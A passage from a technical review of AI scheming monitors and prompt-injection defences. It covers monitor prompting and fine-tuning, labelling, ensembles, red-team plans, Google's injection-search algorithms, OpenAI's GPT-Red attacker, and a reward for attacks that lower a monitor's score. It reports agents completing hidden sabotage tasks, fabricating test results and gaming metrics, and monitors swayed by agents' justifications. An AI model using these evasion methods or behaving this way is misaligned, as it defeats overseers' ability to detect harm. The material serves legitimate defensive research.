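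The monitors in this work are action-only, meaning they read the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and its visible output, but never its private reasoning. Storf and colleagues point out that written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its decision, that RL can make it illegible, and that future models may not reason in readable text at all. In an earlier post on the same approach, *Building Black-box Scheming Monitors*, the monitor could also read the reasoning. But when Storf and colleagues compared the two set-ups, the monitors with access to reasoning caught some agents that had revealed the hidden task in their reasoning and left no evidence of it in their tool calls.

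Hiding the reasoning also removes one place where an agent could argue with its monitor, but the agent can still put arguments in code comments, files it writes and reports to the user.

### What better prompts achieved

For most of the paper, Storf and colleagues optimise a monitor by looking for a better prompt, without changing its weights. They first tried 15 prompts, 12 of them written by language models, on three frontier models. They then tried to improve the best performers, both by having people revise the prompts after studying the monitor's errors and by using automated optimisers to rewrite the prompts or add examples.

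The test set had 7,500 transcripts from five ControlArena environments. Three frontier models worked in real sandboxes on ordinary tasks, such as setting up cloud storage. In half the transcripts they also had a secret side task, such as adding a hidden administrator account, and a program checked whether they had completed it. About 49% of the runs with a side task failed this check. The researchers left those runs out because they could not tell an agent that had tried and failed from one that had ignored the instruction. The test therefore measures how well a monitor detects successful sabotage.

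Storf and colleagues do not describe any test transcript that contains text aimed at the monitor. One of the five environments, AgentDojo, comes from research on prompt injection, but its injections target the agent.

They measured performance with partial AUC, the area under the curve for false positive rates from 0 to 20%, divided by 0.2 so that a perfect monitor scores 1:

$$\text{pAUC} = \frac{1}{0.2}\int_{0}^{0.2} \text{recall}(f)\,df$$

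Here f is the false positive rate, and guessing gives 0.1. The researchers preferred this measure to logarithmic ones, which were noisy on small samples. But the range is wide for a deployed monitor. At the company with 100,000 transcripts, a false positive rate of 20% would mean about 20,000 false alarms. The imaginary monitor with a logAUC of 0.5, which catches nothing below a false positive rate of 1%, has a partial AUC of 0.95. A high partial AUC is weak evidence about recall at the false positive rates an operator can accept.

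The best combination of model and prompt chosen on Gloom scored 0.853 on the realistic test, and the best chosen on STRIDE scored 0.866. An appendix gives higher scores for the selected prompts, 0.863 and 0.889, so small differences between monitors deserve little weight. Prompts that ranked higher on the synthetic data generally also did better on the realistic test.

Longer optimisation seldom helped. Revising a one-sentence prompt by hand improved the test score, but further work on the best of the 15 prompts mostly left the score unchanged or lowered it. The one exception was on STRIDE, where revising that prompt by hand produced a statistically significant gain.

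Storf and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to prompting. For example, an instruction to be more suspicious of deletions raises the scores of many harmless transcripts along with the bad ones. They found that after three rounds of revision, each fix tended to cause a new failure. They also saw signs that optimisation had begun to fit quirks of the synthetic data. One automatically optimised prompt contains separate advice for content moderation, hiring and resource allocation, which probably reflects the synthetic scenarios more than scheming in general.

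The researchers also selected and refined a monitor on 1,000 ControlArena transcripts that they had kept out of the test. It scored 0.81, no better than the monitors tuned on synthetic transcripts, so the synthetic data were not the only limit on performance. This is a rough check because the experiment used only some of the environments and one round of revision.

Storf and colleagues read the monitors' explanations and found that common misses involved agents that disclosed a suspicious action but presented it as harmless, or that gave a plausible technical justification. The monitors accepted these arguments even though no attacker had tailored them to the monitor. This observation is qualitative and has no count behind it, but it suggests that monitors can perform well on synthetic misbehaviour and still be vulnerable to persuasion.

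### Changing the weights

Fine-tuning can in principle make more local corrections than prompt changes, which affect every transcript. Storf and colleagues tried fine-tuning in a small experiment on Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. They could not fine-tune the frontier models they had used elsewhere because the content filters on those models' fine-tuning services rejected training data about scheming.

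They trained Kimi on all 2,000 synthetic transcripts, with a score of 1 as the correct answer for harmless transcripts and 10 for bad ones. They then tested it on about 6,700 ControlArena transcripts, leaving out those longer than 24,000 tokens. The fine-tuned monitor had a partial AUC of 0.907, practically the same as Kimi with the best of the 15 prompts. Choosing that prompt had already added 0.19 to the untuned model's score. The results for each environment show where the gains came from:

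| Environment | Untuned | Best of 15 prompts | Automated prompt optimisation | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BashBench | 0.977 | 0.993 | 0.994 | 0.991 |
| AgentDojo | 0.731 | 0.990 | 0.995 | 0.988 |
| Infrastructure-as-Code | 0.922 | 0.937 | 0.940 | 0.943 |
| RogueEval | 0.433 | 0.749 | 0.655 | 0.737 |
| SHADE-Arena | 0.479 | 0.784 | 0.833 | 0.826 |

Results depended more on the environment than on the method. RogueEval, in which agents edit code that governs their own operation or evaluation, remained difficult for every version of the monitor. Results on SHADE-Arena would probably be worse without the length limit, which removed 45% of its transcripts. BashBench, where Martin and Roger tested resistance to injections, was easy even for the untuned model. That makes it convenient for measuring the damage an injection does, since the monitor makes few other errors there, but it provides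 little evidence of how a monitor would handle a transcript that is both difficult and manipulative.

Fine-tuning looks like a large success compared with the untuned Kimi, but the advantage disappears when the same model is given a well-chosen prompt, which takes far less work to produce. The comparison with prompts therefore matters for judging any fine-tuned monitor. An experiment that claims robustness from adversarial training needs the same comparison, with a prompt that warns the monitor about manipulation.

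The training target may explain part of the weakness. At higher learning rates, Kimi soon gave almost only the two scores it had seen in training, 1 and 10. By the 80th training step at the highest rate, these made up about 87% of its scores on validation transcripts. That destroys the ranking within each group, which partial AUC depends on. Storf and colleagues therefore chose a very low learning rate and describe the result as a lower bound on what fine-tuning can do. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) argues for training on severity scores from 1 to 10, which give the model a more detailed signal and let operators move their threshold without retraining. Apollo had not fine-tuned any models for that study.

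Kimi learned only from the final score. In the main version of the experiment, the training text also contained reasoning that Kimi had written, but the loss did not include it. Apollo Research's *A scalable monitoring research agenda* (May 2026) describes a more ambitious recipe. A frontier model reasons about transcripts, and a weaker open-weight model learns through SFT to reproduce the good reasoning, a process called distillation. RL then improves the monitor further.

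Apollo Research reports that earlier work of this kind gave encouraging results and that fine-tuning produced clear improvements. The agenda does not give the scores, the test sets, the reward used in RL or the cost of running the monitors, so these results are hard to reconcile with Storf and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning did no better than a good prompt. The difference could be due to distilled reasoning and RL, different data, or a weaker prompt in the comparison.

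Apollo Research's *What makes a good monitoring prompt?* (2026) gives some separate support for teaching the reasoning. It removed one part at a time from a long monitoring prompt and measured how far the scores moved from the reference scores. Stopping the model from writing out its analysis raised the average error the most, by about a quarter of a point on the ten-point scale. A small monitor trained to write such an analysis might keep some of this benefit without the long prompt.

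Distillation can also copy the teacher's weaknesses. If a frontier model accepts an agent's excuse for deleting a backup, a student model trained on its reasoning learns to accept similar excuses. Trainers can discard reasoning that leads to the wrong score only if they know the correct score.

### Labelling with the answer in hand

Developers need correct labels on many transcripts to train a good monitor, and the obvious way to get them is to use a monitor that is already good. Suppose a pipeline generates 1,000 transcripts of misbehaviour, and the trainers check them with an ordinary monitor that recognises 70%. Discarding the other 300 would remove the subtle cases from the training set, while labelling them harmless would teach the new monitor to overlook them. If the trainers also discarded missed cases from the test set, the old monitor would have perfect recall on it, because only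 the cases it had caught would remain.

The problem is worse in adversarial training, where the most important transcripts are those that deceive the current monitor. If an ordinary monitor labelled them, it would get many wrong.

*Building Black-box Scheming Monitors* first labelled some of its test transcripts using a model prompted to look for reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. The researchers' monitor then found several cases of scheming in the same transcripts that the labeller had missed. They went on to use a wider set of prompts and more human review, but acknowledged that the labelling models probably shared blind spots with the monitors.

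Privileged labelling avoids much of this by giving the labeller information that the monitor will not have. Storf and colleagues' filters are given the strategy that the writing model was told to follow. In a session of 200 messages, a monitor may have to find a deletion in message 140 that nobody requested. The privileged labeller is told that the transcript should contain such a deletion and only has to confirm that it happened. A model that would have missed the deletion unaided can often verify it, so a mediocre monitor can produce labels good enough to train a better one. *AgentDoG* (2026), which describes a guard model for agents, applies a related check to its synthetic data. A transcript counts as unsafe only if the harm is observable in the steps that follow the risk and attributable to the agent's decisions.

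Apollo Research has since applied privileged labelling to real coding sessions. Its agenda describes a library of more than 40 failure modes, some drawn from actual incidents and others from theoretical concerns such as scheming. A language model edits a failure into a real session, so the surrounding material stays realistic. Apollo used this method to build 2,904 transcripts covering five types of failure, including exposed passwords and unwanted deletions, and discarded those that seemed implausible.

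The editing model aims for a certain severity but may miss it. Apollo therefore passed each transcript through several models and several stages of scoring and correction, with the details of the inserted failure available throughout. This labelling pipeline uses far more computation per transcript than a deployed monitor could. The researchers adjusted the pipeline until it agreed with their judgement in 99 of 100 cases they reviewed by hand. Because they adjusted it to reach that figure, its agreement on new transcripts may be lower.

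Apollo warns that some circularity remains. Language models produced the reference scores, so a monitor does well by matching them, even where they are wrong. The labeller knows which failure was inserted but still has to judge how serious it is. If an agent's justification persuades both the monitor and the labeller that a deletion was minor, the label will not correct the monitor's mistake.

Privileged information also helps less with the harmless transcripts, because it covers only misbehaviour that someone inserted. *Building Black-box Scheming Monitors* found that agents without sabotage instructions sometimes fabricated successful test results or created fake software packages to make tests pass. Storf and colleagues labelled every ControlArena transcript without a side task as harmless. Their narrower definition of scheming excludes many of these lesser deceptions, but if a monitor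 had correctly flagged scheming in one of these transcripts, the flag would still have counted as a false positive.

### Ensembles, debate and monitors with tools

A large labelled dataset lets researchers compare ways of organising monitors as well as ways of training them. Apollo's agenda lists several ways of organising them. An ensemble combines the scores of several monitors. In debate, one monitor argues that a transcript is serious, another argues that it is not, and a third model decides. An agentic monitor investigates a transcript over several steps, for instance by running code or looking up similar cases.

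Apollo Research reported in May that debate and agentic monitors had not beaten simple ensembles, while ensembles and fine-tuning had brought clear improvements. It described these results as early and published no figures. The results apply to the versions Apollo tried, and a better debate procedure might do better.

In the July study, Apollo had 16 models score the 2,904 transcripts and compared their scores with the reference scores. The most accurate single model was off by an average of 0.90 points on the ten-point scale. The best ensemble of two models was off by 0.85, and the best ensemble of three by 0.82. Apollo chose these ensembles after seeing the results on the same transcripts, so the improvement on new transcripts is probably smaller.

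Averaging different models worked better than running one model repeatedly. The benefit depends on the monitors making different mistakes. If one monitor tends to score a point too high and another a point too low, their average is about right, but running the first one twice doesn't correct its error. Errors were strongly correlated within the Claude and GPT families, with coefficients up to 0.78 among the Claude models, and the best ensembles all combined models from different providers.

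If the same holds for manipulation, an ensemble of related models would offer little protection, because an argument that persuades one would often persuade the others. An ensemble of models from several providers would be harder to persuade all at once. Apollo's study tested neither ensemble against manipulation, since its inserted failures did not include text designed to influence the monitor.

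Prompted frontier models are expensive to run on every transcript. Apollo's prices were about $0.04 per transcript for Gemini 3 Flash, $0.42 for Claude Opus 4.8 and $0.89 for a recommended group of three large models. For the company with 100,000 transcripts, that is roughly $4,000, $42,000 and $89,000. A fine-tuned open-weight model would be attractive if it matched the large models at a price closer to Gemini 3 Flash's.

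Apollo Research's own product still relies on prompted models. *Announcing Watcher Live* describes a monitor that approves or blocks the actions of coding agents. Fixed rules handle the simplest cases, a cheap model screens the rest, and Claude Opus 4.7 decides on any actions that model escalates. Apollo reports that the monitor caught 92.9% of high-severity failures and blocked none of the benign actions in a set of 1,965 tool calls. These are a vendor's figures for inserted failures, and Apollo used the same evaluations to choose the models and thresholds.

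### The plan for red-team rounds

The data and fine-tuned monitors lay the groundwork for repeated rounds of red-teaming and retraining, which Apollo's agenda treats as the main way to improve further. An automated red team would attack the monitor, and Apollo would retrain it on the resulting transcripts with SFT or RL. The agenda describes this loop as planned work and reports no results from it. Apollo Research's *From Research to Product* lists a pilot campaign in July 2026 to red-team Anthropic's auto mode, but that campaign tests an existing monitor and is not a cycle of attack and retraining.

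Before each retraining, the developers would have to confirm that the transcripts contain the misbehaviour, because the easiest way for an attacker to get a low score is to leave it out. Storf and colleagues had a similar problem in STRIDE. The model that checked for realism sometimes flagged the misbehaviour itself, and the writing model responded by removing it. The researchers fixed this by telling both models to ignore the misbehaviour when judging or improving realism. An attacker rewarded for low scores would have a stronger incentive to remove the misbehaviour than the writing model did.

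The agenda proposes using side tasks that a program can check wherever possible. If the attacker's task is to open a private database to the internet, a script can check whether the database is open, and no argument in the transcript will affect the result. Apollo considers ControlArena and similar environments a good start but says they do not yet scale far enough to supply these tasks. Outcomes that no program can check still need privileged labelling, which remains partly vulnerable to persuasion.

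The simplest red team in the plan is a prompted agent with a library of attack strategies and a place to record what works. A stronger one would be a model fine-tuned to attack. Apollo eventually wants to run a varied population of attackers in parallel and train the monitor on all their attacks together. Variety matters because training on one attack family can leave a model vulnerable to others, as Tamber and colleagues found with text-scoring models. A lone attacker that finds one successful approach will also probably keep using it until the monitor learns to resist it.

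In the full version of the plan, attackers and defenders would train together, with hundreds of red teams against hundreds of separate monitors. Apollo envisions spending roughly $10 million to $100 million in the best case. Researchers have measured repeated rounds of attack and defence for guardrails, but at a much smaller scale.

The agenda does not specify whether the attackers would also produce harmless transcripts containing manipulative text. Such transcripts would help keep the monitor from treating manipulation as proof of misbehaviour. A red team rewarded only for hiding misbehaviour has no reason to write them, but rewarding it for causing false alarms would give it one.

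Apollo also wants to hand much of the work to AI agents, since most of it consists of raising a measurable score. It eventually imagines thousands of agents working continuously, but so far it has a basic system in which agents run some tasks for more than ten hours. Apollo describes the results as ranging from surprisingly good to useless. The agents often overfit to a small problem in a dataset, and they still regularly exploit flaws in the metric they are supposed to improve. Storf and colleagues' experience with prompts suggests that tests on fresh data will be needed to tell whether the scores such agents report are real gains. *StepGuard* (2026), which trains a guardrail for agents on synthetic transcripts, also lists adaptive adversaries among the things its evaluations do not cover.

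Apollo's main hope is that the rounds favour the defender, because the monitor improves each time while the models it will eventually watch get no corresponding chance to adapt to it. Apollo expects that after enough rounds, no off-the-shelf attacker will easily beat the monitor. This will work only if developers don't train their agents against the monitor and the simulated attackers find the kinds of manipulation that more capable models would come up with unaided.

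## Generating injections automatically for Gemini and GPT-5.6

Apollo's planned red-team rounds need an attacker that can produce new manipulation faster than people can write it. Google and OpenAI have each built such an attacker and trained production models on its attacks. The defenders in both projects are agents that come across injections in emails, web pages and files while working for a user, and an attack succeeds if the agent follows the injected instructions. A monitor doesn't take such actions, so these results don't measure how well one resists manipulation. The methods could work for monitors if developers changed what the attacker writes and what counts as success.

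### Google's four ways to write an injection

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind tested Gemini and then trained it on the attacks that worked. In a typical scenario, a user asks Gemini to summarise the latest email, which comes from an attacker. The email contains an injection telling Gemini to forward a private detail from the conversation, such as a passport number. The attacker doesn't know the number or the conversation, so the same injection has to work on many users.

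For each scenario, the researchers therefore created 2,000 prompts, each with its own synthetic conversation and private detail. An attack algorithm improves its injection on one part of this set, and the researchers measure the result on another part. The attack success rate of an injection a is

$$\text{ASR}(a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{A}\big(M(u_i, d_i, a),\, d_i\big)$$

Here u<sub>i</sub> is the user's side of conversation i, d<sub>i</sub> is the private detail in it, and M is Gemini's output. 𝒜 equals 1 if that output contains a working function call that sends d<sub>i</sub> to the attacker, and 0 otherwise. The attacker looks for the a that maximizes this average.

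Three algorithms search for injections. In Actor-Critic, one model proposes an injection, Gemini returns the probability that it would comply, and another model suggests improvements. Beam Search starts with a direct request and appends random tokens, keeping those that raise the probability of compliance. TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) uses only Gemini's final output, which makes the search harder. Gemini either sends the private detail or doesn't, and most failures don't show how close the attempt came. The researchers therefore counted the edits needed to turn Gemini's output into the function call the attacker wanted.

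Each of these searches yields a handful of successful injections. In a fourth method, Linear Generation, a language model is shown those injections and adapts them to new scenarios, producing many thousands in varied styles. Google used this method mainly to generate training data.

Gemini 2.0 had little resistance to injections without extra defences. In every scenario, at least one algorithm found an injection that worked on more than 70% of the test prompts, and producing a highly successful injection cost less than $10.

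Two of the defences that Shi and colleagues tried resemble monitors. In one, a separate model reads the retrieved text and Gemini's response and judges whether an injection took control. In the other, the model sees the user's request and the response but never the untrusted text, much as auto mode's classifier never sees tool results. These classifiers were only moderately successful, even against injections optimised with no defence in place. The researchers then repeated the search with each defence switched on. Across eight defences and three algorithms, the new injections did at least as well as the old ones in 16 of 24 cases. They suspect that in the other eight cases, the defence gave the search a noisy signal without making the system safer.

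The judges had only prompts and no training on attacks, so the experiment doesn't show what adversarial training would add. An attack also had to both control Gemini and evade the judge, whereas a monitored model that misbehaves on its own initiative only has to evade the judge.

### Fine-tuning on the attacks

Google built its training set in three steps. The researchers first generated conversations involving many tools and kinds of private data. They then ran the search algorithms and passed the successful injections to Linear Generation. Finally, to get an example of good behaviour for each attack, they ran Gemini with a warning in its prompt not to disclose private information, kept the responses in which it resisted, and filtered these with the judge that sees only the user's request and the response. They produced Gemini 2.5 by fine-tuning the model on the resulting pairs and also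 using RL, which doesn't need example responses.

The third step would be much simpler for a monitor that outputs only a score, because its correct output is just the label.

Email functions appeared in the training data and calendar functions did not. Shi and colleagues ran the three searches afresh against the new model, with these success rates in percent:

| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
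|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8 | 53.6 | 100 | 94.6 |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2 | 40.8 | 96.8 | 59.6 |
| Beam Search | 74.8 | 4.2 | 98.6 | 0 |

The paper reports an average reduction of about 47%, which matches the average drop in percentage points across the six pairs. Much of that drop comes from Beam Search, which produces strings of random tokens. Its success rate fell by 85 points on average, compared with 29 for the two algorithms that write readable text. A capable agent trying to influence a monitor would probably write fluent prose, so the 29-point drop is more relevant. The researchers think Gemini 2.5's greater capability partly explains why the success rates of the readable attacks fell less. They had previously noticed that models that follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack.

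Testing with old attacks would have made Gemini 2.5 look far more robust. The researchers collected 1,799 prompts with injections optimised against Gemini 2.0, using five tools absent from the training data. These injections succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 but only 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5. Martin and Roger's injection test used a variant of this pipeline, so it could also overstate robustness.

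The warning alone worked better than the training alone. In the calendar scenario, a freshly optimised TAP attack succeeded 10.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 with the warning in its prompt, and 94.6% of the time against the fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 without it. Against Gemini 2.5 with the warning, it succeeded 6.2% of the time. Shi and colleagues suspect that the warning suits their narrow test too well, and it would also hinder a user who wants to share private information. Warning a monitor to ignore any score requested in the transcript would not have that drawback. As with Storf and colleagues' fine-tuned monitor, a well-prompted model is the baseline that training has to beat.

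The training did not visibly reduce Gemini's general ability. At its launch, the model matched other leading models on LMArena, a public leaderboard based on people's preferences. But the researchers used the same algorithms for training and testing, and they say any protection against unknown attacks cannot be quantified. Google has published less about later versions. According to VentureBeat, Google claims in the Gemini 3 model card that the model is more resistant to injections, but does not give absolute success rates for them.

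### One iteration of GPT-Red's self-play

Google's search algorithms improve individual injections, but the models that write them don't learn from one search to the next. In *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI used RL to train an attacker model, which began as a copy of GPT-5.5, to write injections, and trained the models defending against it at the same time.

Each iteration starts with an environment, which consists of a conversation, a set of files and a defender. For example, the user might have asked a coding agent to fix a bug. The training program chooses a place for the injection, such as one search result, and a goal for the attacker, such as getting the agent to delete a directory. GPT-Red typically receives the user's latest message and the original text at the chosen place.

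GPT-Red then drafts an injection and tries it on the defender. A tool inserts the draft, runs the defender and returns what the defender did, often with the probabilities of its output tokens and comments from judge models. GPT-Red can revise and try again until it chooses to stop or runs out of time. The training program discards these trial runs and bases the reward only on the final submission.

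A validity check follows, and an invalid attack gets a reward of zero. If the attack is valid, the program inserts it and the defender resumes work from that point. GPT-Red earns a reward if the defender carries out the harmful goal, and the defender earns one if it resists and still fixes the bug. The defender has to fix the bug because an agent that ignored every search result would resist every injection in them but be of little use. RL then updates both models.

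Trial runs make the attacker much more efficient. In one experiment, an untrained attacker either submitted independent drafts or revised a draft after seeing the defender's response. Revision succeeded more often for the same number of queries, and its advantage grew as that number increased.

Wallace and colleagues tested whether training the attacker helps the defender. They trained a smaller GPT-5-series model against a fixed prompted attacker, against one with access to trial runs, and in self-play. They then measured resistance to held-out direct injections, in which a user's message tries to override the developer's instructions. The model improved fastest and achieved the best final result with self-play. This is better evidence for self-play than a comparison between successive products, because the three experiments differed mainly in the attacker.

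### Why validity and variety matter

An attacker rewarded for success will look for shortcuts. It might rewrite a part of the environment that no outsider could reach, such as the format of the search tool or the user's own instruction file. A defender trained on such attacks would learn to resist attacks that don't happen in practice, and might come to distrust its user. GPT-Red is therefore allowed to change only a single tool response or a few unprivileged files. Programs and language models reject submissions that break this limit, and sometimes enforce a maximum length or a data format.

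The automatic grader can also be flawed. Wallace and colleagues report that attackers often exploited ambiguous cases, in which the grader recorded a violation although the defender had arguably done nothing wrong. Basing rewards on these cases would train the defender to satisfy a faulty rule. Wallace and colleagues also trained GPT-Red to elicit forbidden content, and rejected attacks that already contained the content and asked only for a superficial change, such as a translation.

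Training against a variety of defenders keeps the attacker from relying on one kind of attack. In early runs with a single defender, attackers often settled on a narrow class of attacks. The researchers then trained an attacker against nine fixed defenders and tested the attacks it found for each one on the other eight. Many failed against the others, which suggests the attacker had learned to look for the weaknesses of the specific model it was attacking. The final GPT-Red trained against a range of OpenAI's earlier models up to GPT-5.5.

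The environments need variety for a similar reason. If all the injections were in emails, the defender might learn to be careful only with email. This effect can be large. In Google's table, fine-tuning lowered TAP's success rate from close to 100% to 53.6% with the email function, but only to 94.6% with the calendar function. OpenAI builds its environments from the tasks it already uses to train ordinary abilities, including web research, office tools, programming and computer use through screenshots. The program interrupts a task and lets the attacker edit one part of what the agent reads, so each new type of task can become a new place to attack.

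### What GPT-Red and GPT-5.6 achieved

Training GPT-Red took about as much computing power as the RL stage of a recent production GPT-5 model. Wallace and colleagues call it the largest documented training run for safety, but they give no figure in hours or dollars.

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with people by recreating a public contest. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the original, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, while the human participants succeeded in 13%.

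Some of that advantage comes from the trial runs. A prompted GPT-5.5 did about as well as the people when it had to submit a single attack without querying the defender, and much better when it could query it. The people also received live feedback, but they divided their effort among many models. Wallace and colleagues caution that humans may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses.

GPT-Red found working attacks against every earlier model in the GPT-5 series. Some of its attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often when the researchers replayed them on older models that it had not trained against. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red also attacked a real AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office and achieved all three of its goals, including cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50.

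OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks in the RL training of GPT-5.6, the model series it released before GPT-6 Astra. To make the test harder than the training, the researchers ranked attacks by strength, trained on the weaker half and tested on the stronger half. They also kept one dataset from each domain, and all of agentic coding, out of training. After training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks on these tests. When GPT-Red wrote new attacks in the recreated contest, fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded.

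Results were even better for direct injections, where GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version, failed on only 0.05% of those that GPT-Red wrote. The largest improvement was on attacks that imitate the defender's own reasoning. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these, and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. The experiments on role confusion suggest that such attacks would work, but training appears to have removed most of their advantage. A monitor would have to learn a finer distinction, because some transcripts legitimately contain another model's reasoning.

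The experiment's design limits what we can conclude from these figures in two ways. First, GPT-Red supplied both the training attacks and many of the test attacks, and its own training ended before GPT-5.6 learned from it. It could try draft attacks on GPT-5.6 but could not learn new strategies from doing so. Second, Wallace and colleagues don't report a version of GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red's attacks, so other changes to the model may account for part of the gain. OpenAI states that ordinary capabilities were unaffected and that the gains did not come from refusing legitimate requests, but its announcement gives no figures for either claim.

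### A competitor's measurement

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 contains a less favourable result. On a benchmark of injections, an attacker's chance of succeeding within 15 attempts was 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol, 20.8% against its predecessor GPT-5.5 and 2.0% against Opus 5. By this measure, OpenAI had made almost no progress between the two models. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes the passage without adding any measurements, and comments that preventing injections is impossible in general, although developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases.

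Anthropic competes with OpenAI and decided which results to publish, but it built the benchmark with Gray Swan, which ran the public contest, as well as British and American government institutes and other developers. The benchmark uses 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks, which Anthropic says it selected because they worked on several target models. Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards and its competitors' models through public interfaces that may have included safeguards. Such safeguards would have lowered the success rate of attacks on OpenAI's models, so they can't explain why GPT-5.6 did badly.

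Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in the number of attempts. In Anthropic's test, a single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports an average of 3.77% in OpenAI's tests of indirect injections, which reach an agent through tools and documents. The two figures are close, although they come from different attacks. The 0.05% in OpenAI's announcement covers only direct injections, which Anthropic's test did not measure.

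If each attempt had an independent 3.1% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 38% of the time (1 − 0.969<sup>15</sup>). The reported figure is 20.0%, which suggests that successes are concentrated in some scenarios and rare in others. The average success rate per attempt doesn't show this difference, and a patient attacker would focus on the weak scenarios.

The measure can't explain why the two companies disagree about progress. OpenAI found steady improvement from one model to the next, while Anthropic found almost none between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. Nor do they agree on the order of the three versions of GPT-5.6:

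| Version | OpenAI, average success of indirect attacks | Anthropic, success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

A plausible reason is that the attacks differ. GPT-Red tailors each attack to the defender it faces, and GPT-5.6 trained on attacks of this kind. People wrote the contest's attacks, and Anthropic kept those that worked across models. Training against tailored attacks may do little to protect against attacks that work across models, as Tamber and colleagues found with text scorers.

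But GPT-5.6 also resisted every human attack in the 2025 contest's dataset, apart from one that the grader had scored wrongly, so whether a human or a machine wrote the attacks doesn't explain the results by itself. The newer attacks may be stronger, or the new scenarios may differ more from OpenAI's training tasks. The companies may also have used different reasoning settings. Running GPT-Red and the new human attacks on the same models under the same settings would separate these explanations.

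Anthropic's other tests show that one benchmark is not enough to judge its models either. On the shared benchmark, attacks on Claude Mythos 5 had a 2.6% success rate within 15 attempts, but in a browser test with attacks by professional red-teamers, 29.7% of individual attempts succeeded. Claude Sonnet 5 did worse on the benchmark, at 5.9%, but far better in the browser test, at 0.93%. An automated attacker was given 200 attempts against Opus 5 with extended reasoning in each of 40 coding scenarios. Only 0.56% of all attempts worked, but the attacker succeeded at least once in 13 of the scenarios. Gray Swan had optimised that attacker on earlier models, so one trained against Opus 5 might do better.

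A monitored model may get fewer attempts. If the operator shuts an agent down the first time the monitor flags it, the success rate of a single attempt matters most. The success rate over many attempts matters if the attacker can practise on a copy of the monitor or if flags have no consequences.

### Aiming the attacks at a monitor

GPT-Red is allowed to edit only one tool response or a few files because an outsider is unlikely to control more. An attacker that targets a monitor should be able to write everything the monitored model writes, including code comments and any visible reasoning. It should not be able to change the user's messages, the monitor's criteria or the recorded output of real tools. A monitor trained on transcripts with altered tool outputs would learn to distrust evidence that a real agent could not have changed.

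Attacks by outsiders need a separate setting, in which the attacker would still be limited to one tool response, as GPT-Red is, but its text would have to both take over the agent and escape the monitor. The contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran partly matches this setting. Participants usually had to hide the harm from someone reading the agent's final reply, whereas a monitor that also reads the tool calls has more evidence.

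Success also needs a new definition. GPT-Red succeeds when the defender does something harmful, whereas a monitor-directed attack succeeds when a bad transcript gets a lower score than it would have had without the attack. A suitable reward for the attacker would be

$$r(a) = V(a)\,\big[s(\tau) - s(a(\tau))\big]$$

where τ is the original transcript, a(τ) is the transcript with the attacker's text, and s is the monitor's score. V(a) is 1 if the attack is valid and 0 if it isn't. Suppose a transcript in which an agent deletes the user's only backup scores 0.9, and added text reduces this to 0.3. The reward is then 0.6. Subtracting from the original score matters because the attacker should get no credit for a transcript that the monitor would have missed anyway. Trainers could add a bonus for falling below the operator's threshold, since a drop from 0.9 to 0.7 changes nothing if the threshold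 is 0.5.

Optimising this reward would probably be easier than what Google attempted. Shi and colleagues struggled because an agent either makes the harmful call or doesn't, whereas a monitor gives a graded score, so trainers can see whether each revision helped. Each trial would also take less compute, because trainers can score a new version without rerunning the agent if only the words around the actions change.

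The misbehaviour has to stay in the transcript throughout, and the validity check matters most for enforcing this. In GPT-Red's environments, the harmful action is the attacker's goal, so an attacker that leaves it out gets no reward. But an attacker trying to fool a monitor would benefit from leaving it out. Keeping the agent's actions fixed while the attacker rewrites the agent's words removes that option and ensures that any change in the score comes from the words. If the attacker controls a live agent instead, trainers need the kind of programmed outcome check that Apollo proposes.

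Adding text to a transcript can make its label wrong even when the actions stay the same. If the attacker could add a message in which the user agrees to the deletion, the transcript would become harmless and a low score would be correct. Under Storf and colleagues' definition, an agent that openly admits to a forbidden act is no longer scheming, so an added confession could also change the label. The validity check therefore has to compare the attacker's claims with the facts in the environment. This is simple for an injected order, which can't justify anything, but much harder for persuasion. A program may be able to confirm that a file is missing, but not that an excuse for deleting it is false.

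Harmless transcripts with ignored injections would serve the same purpose in training the monitor as finishing the user's task does in training OpenAI's defenders. Training several monitors with different base models and criteria would make it harder for the attacker to rely on one trick.

A developer could also start from a model that already resists injections. OpenAI trains its models to rank instructions by source, with system messages above user messages and user messages above tool results. The model can't use this ranking to separate the criteria from the transcript if the monitor prompt puts both in the same message. If the criteria were in the system message and the transcript in a user message, the setup would resemble the direct injections on which GPT-5.6 Sol failed 0.05% of the time. However, Wallace and colleagues did not test GPT-5.6 as a monitor, and many of their direct tasks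 involved simple rules, such as keeping a number secret. Following such a rule is much easier than deciding whether an agent had permission to delete a backup.

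## An attacker and a guardrail trained in alternating rounds

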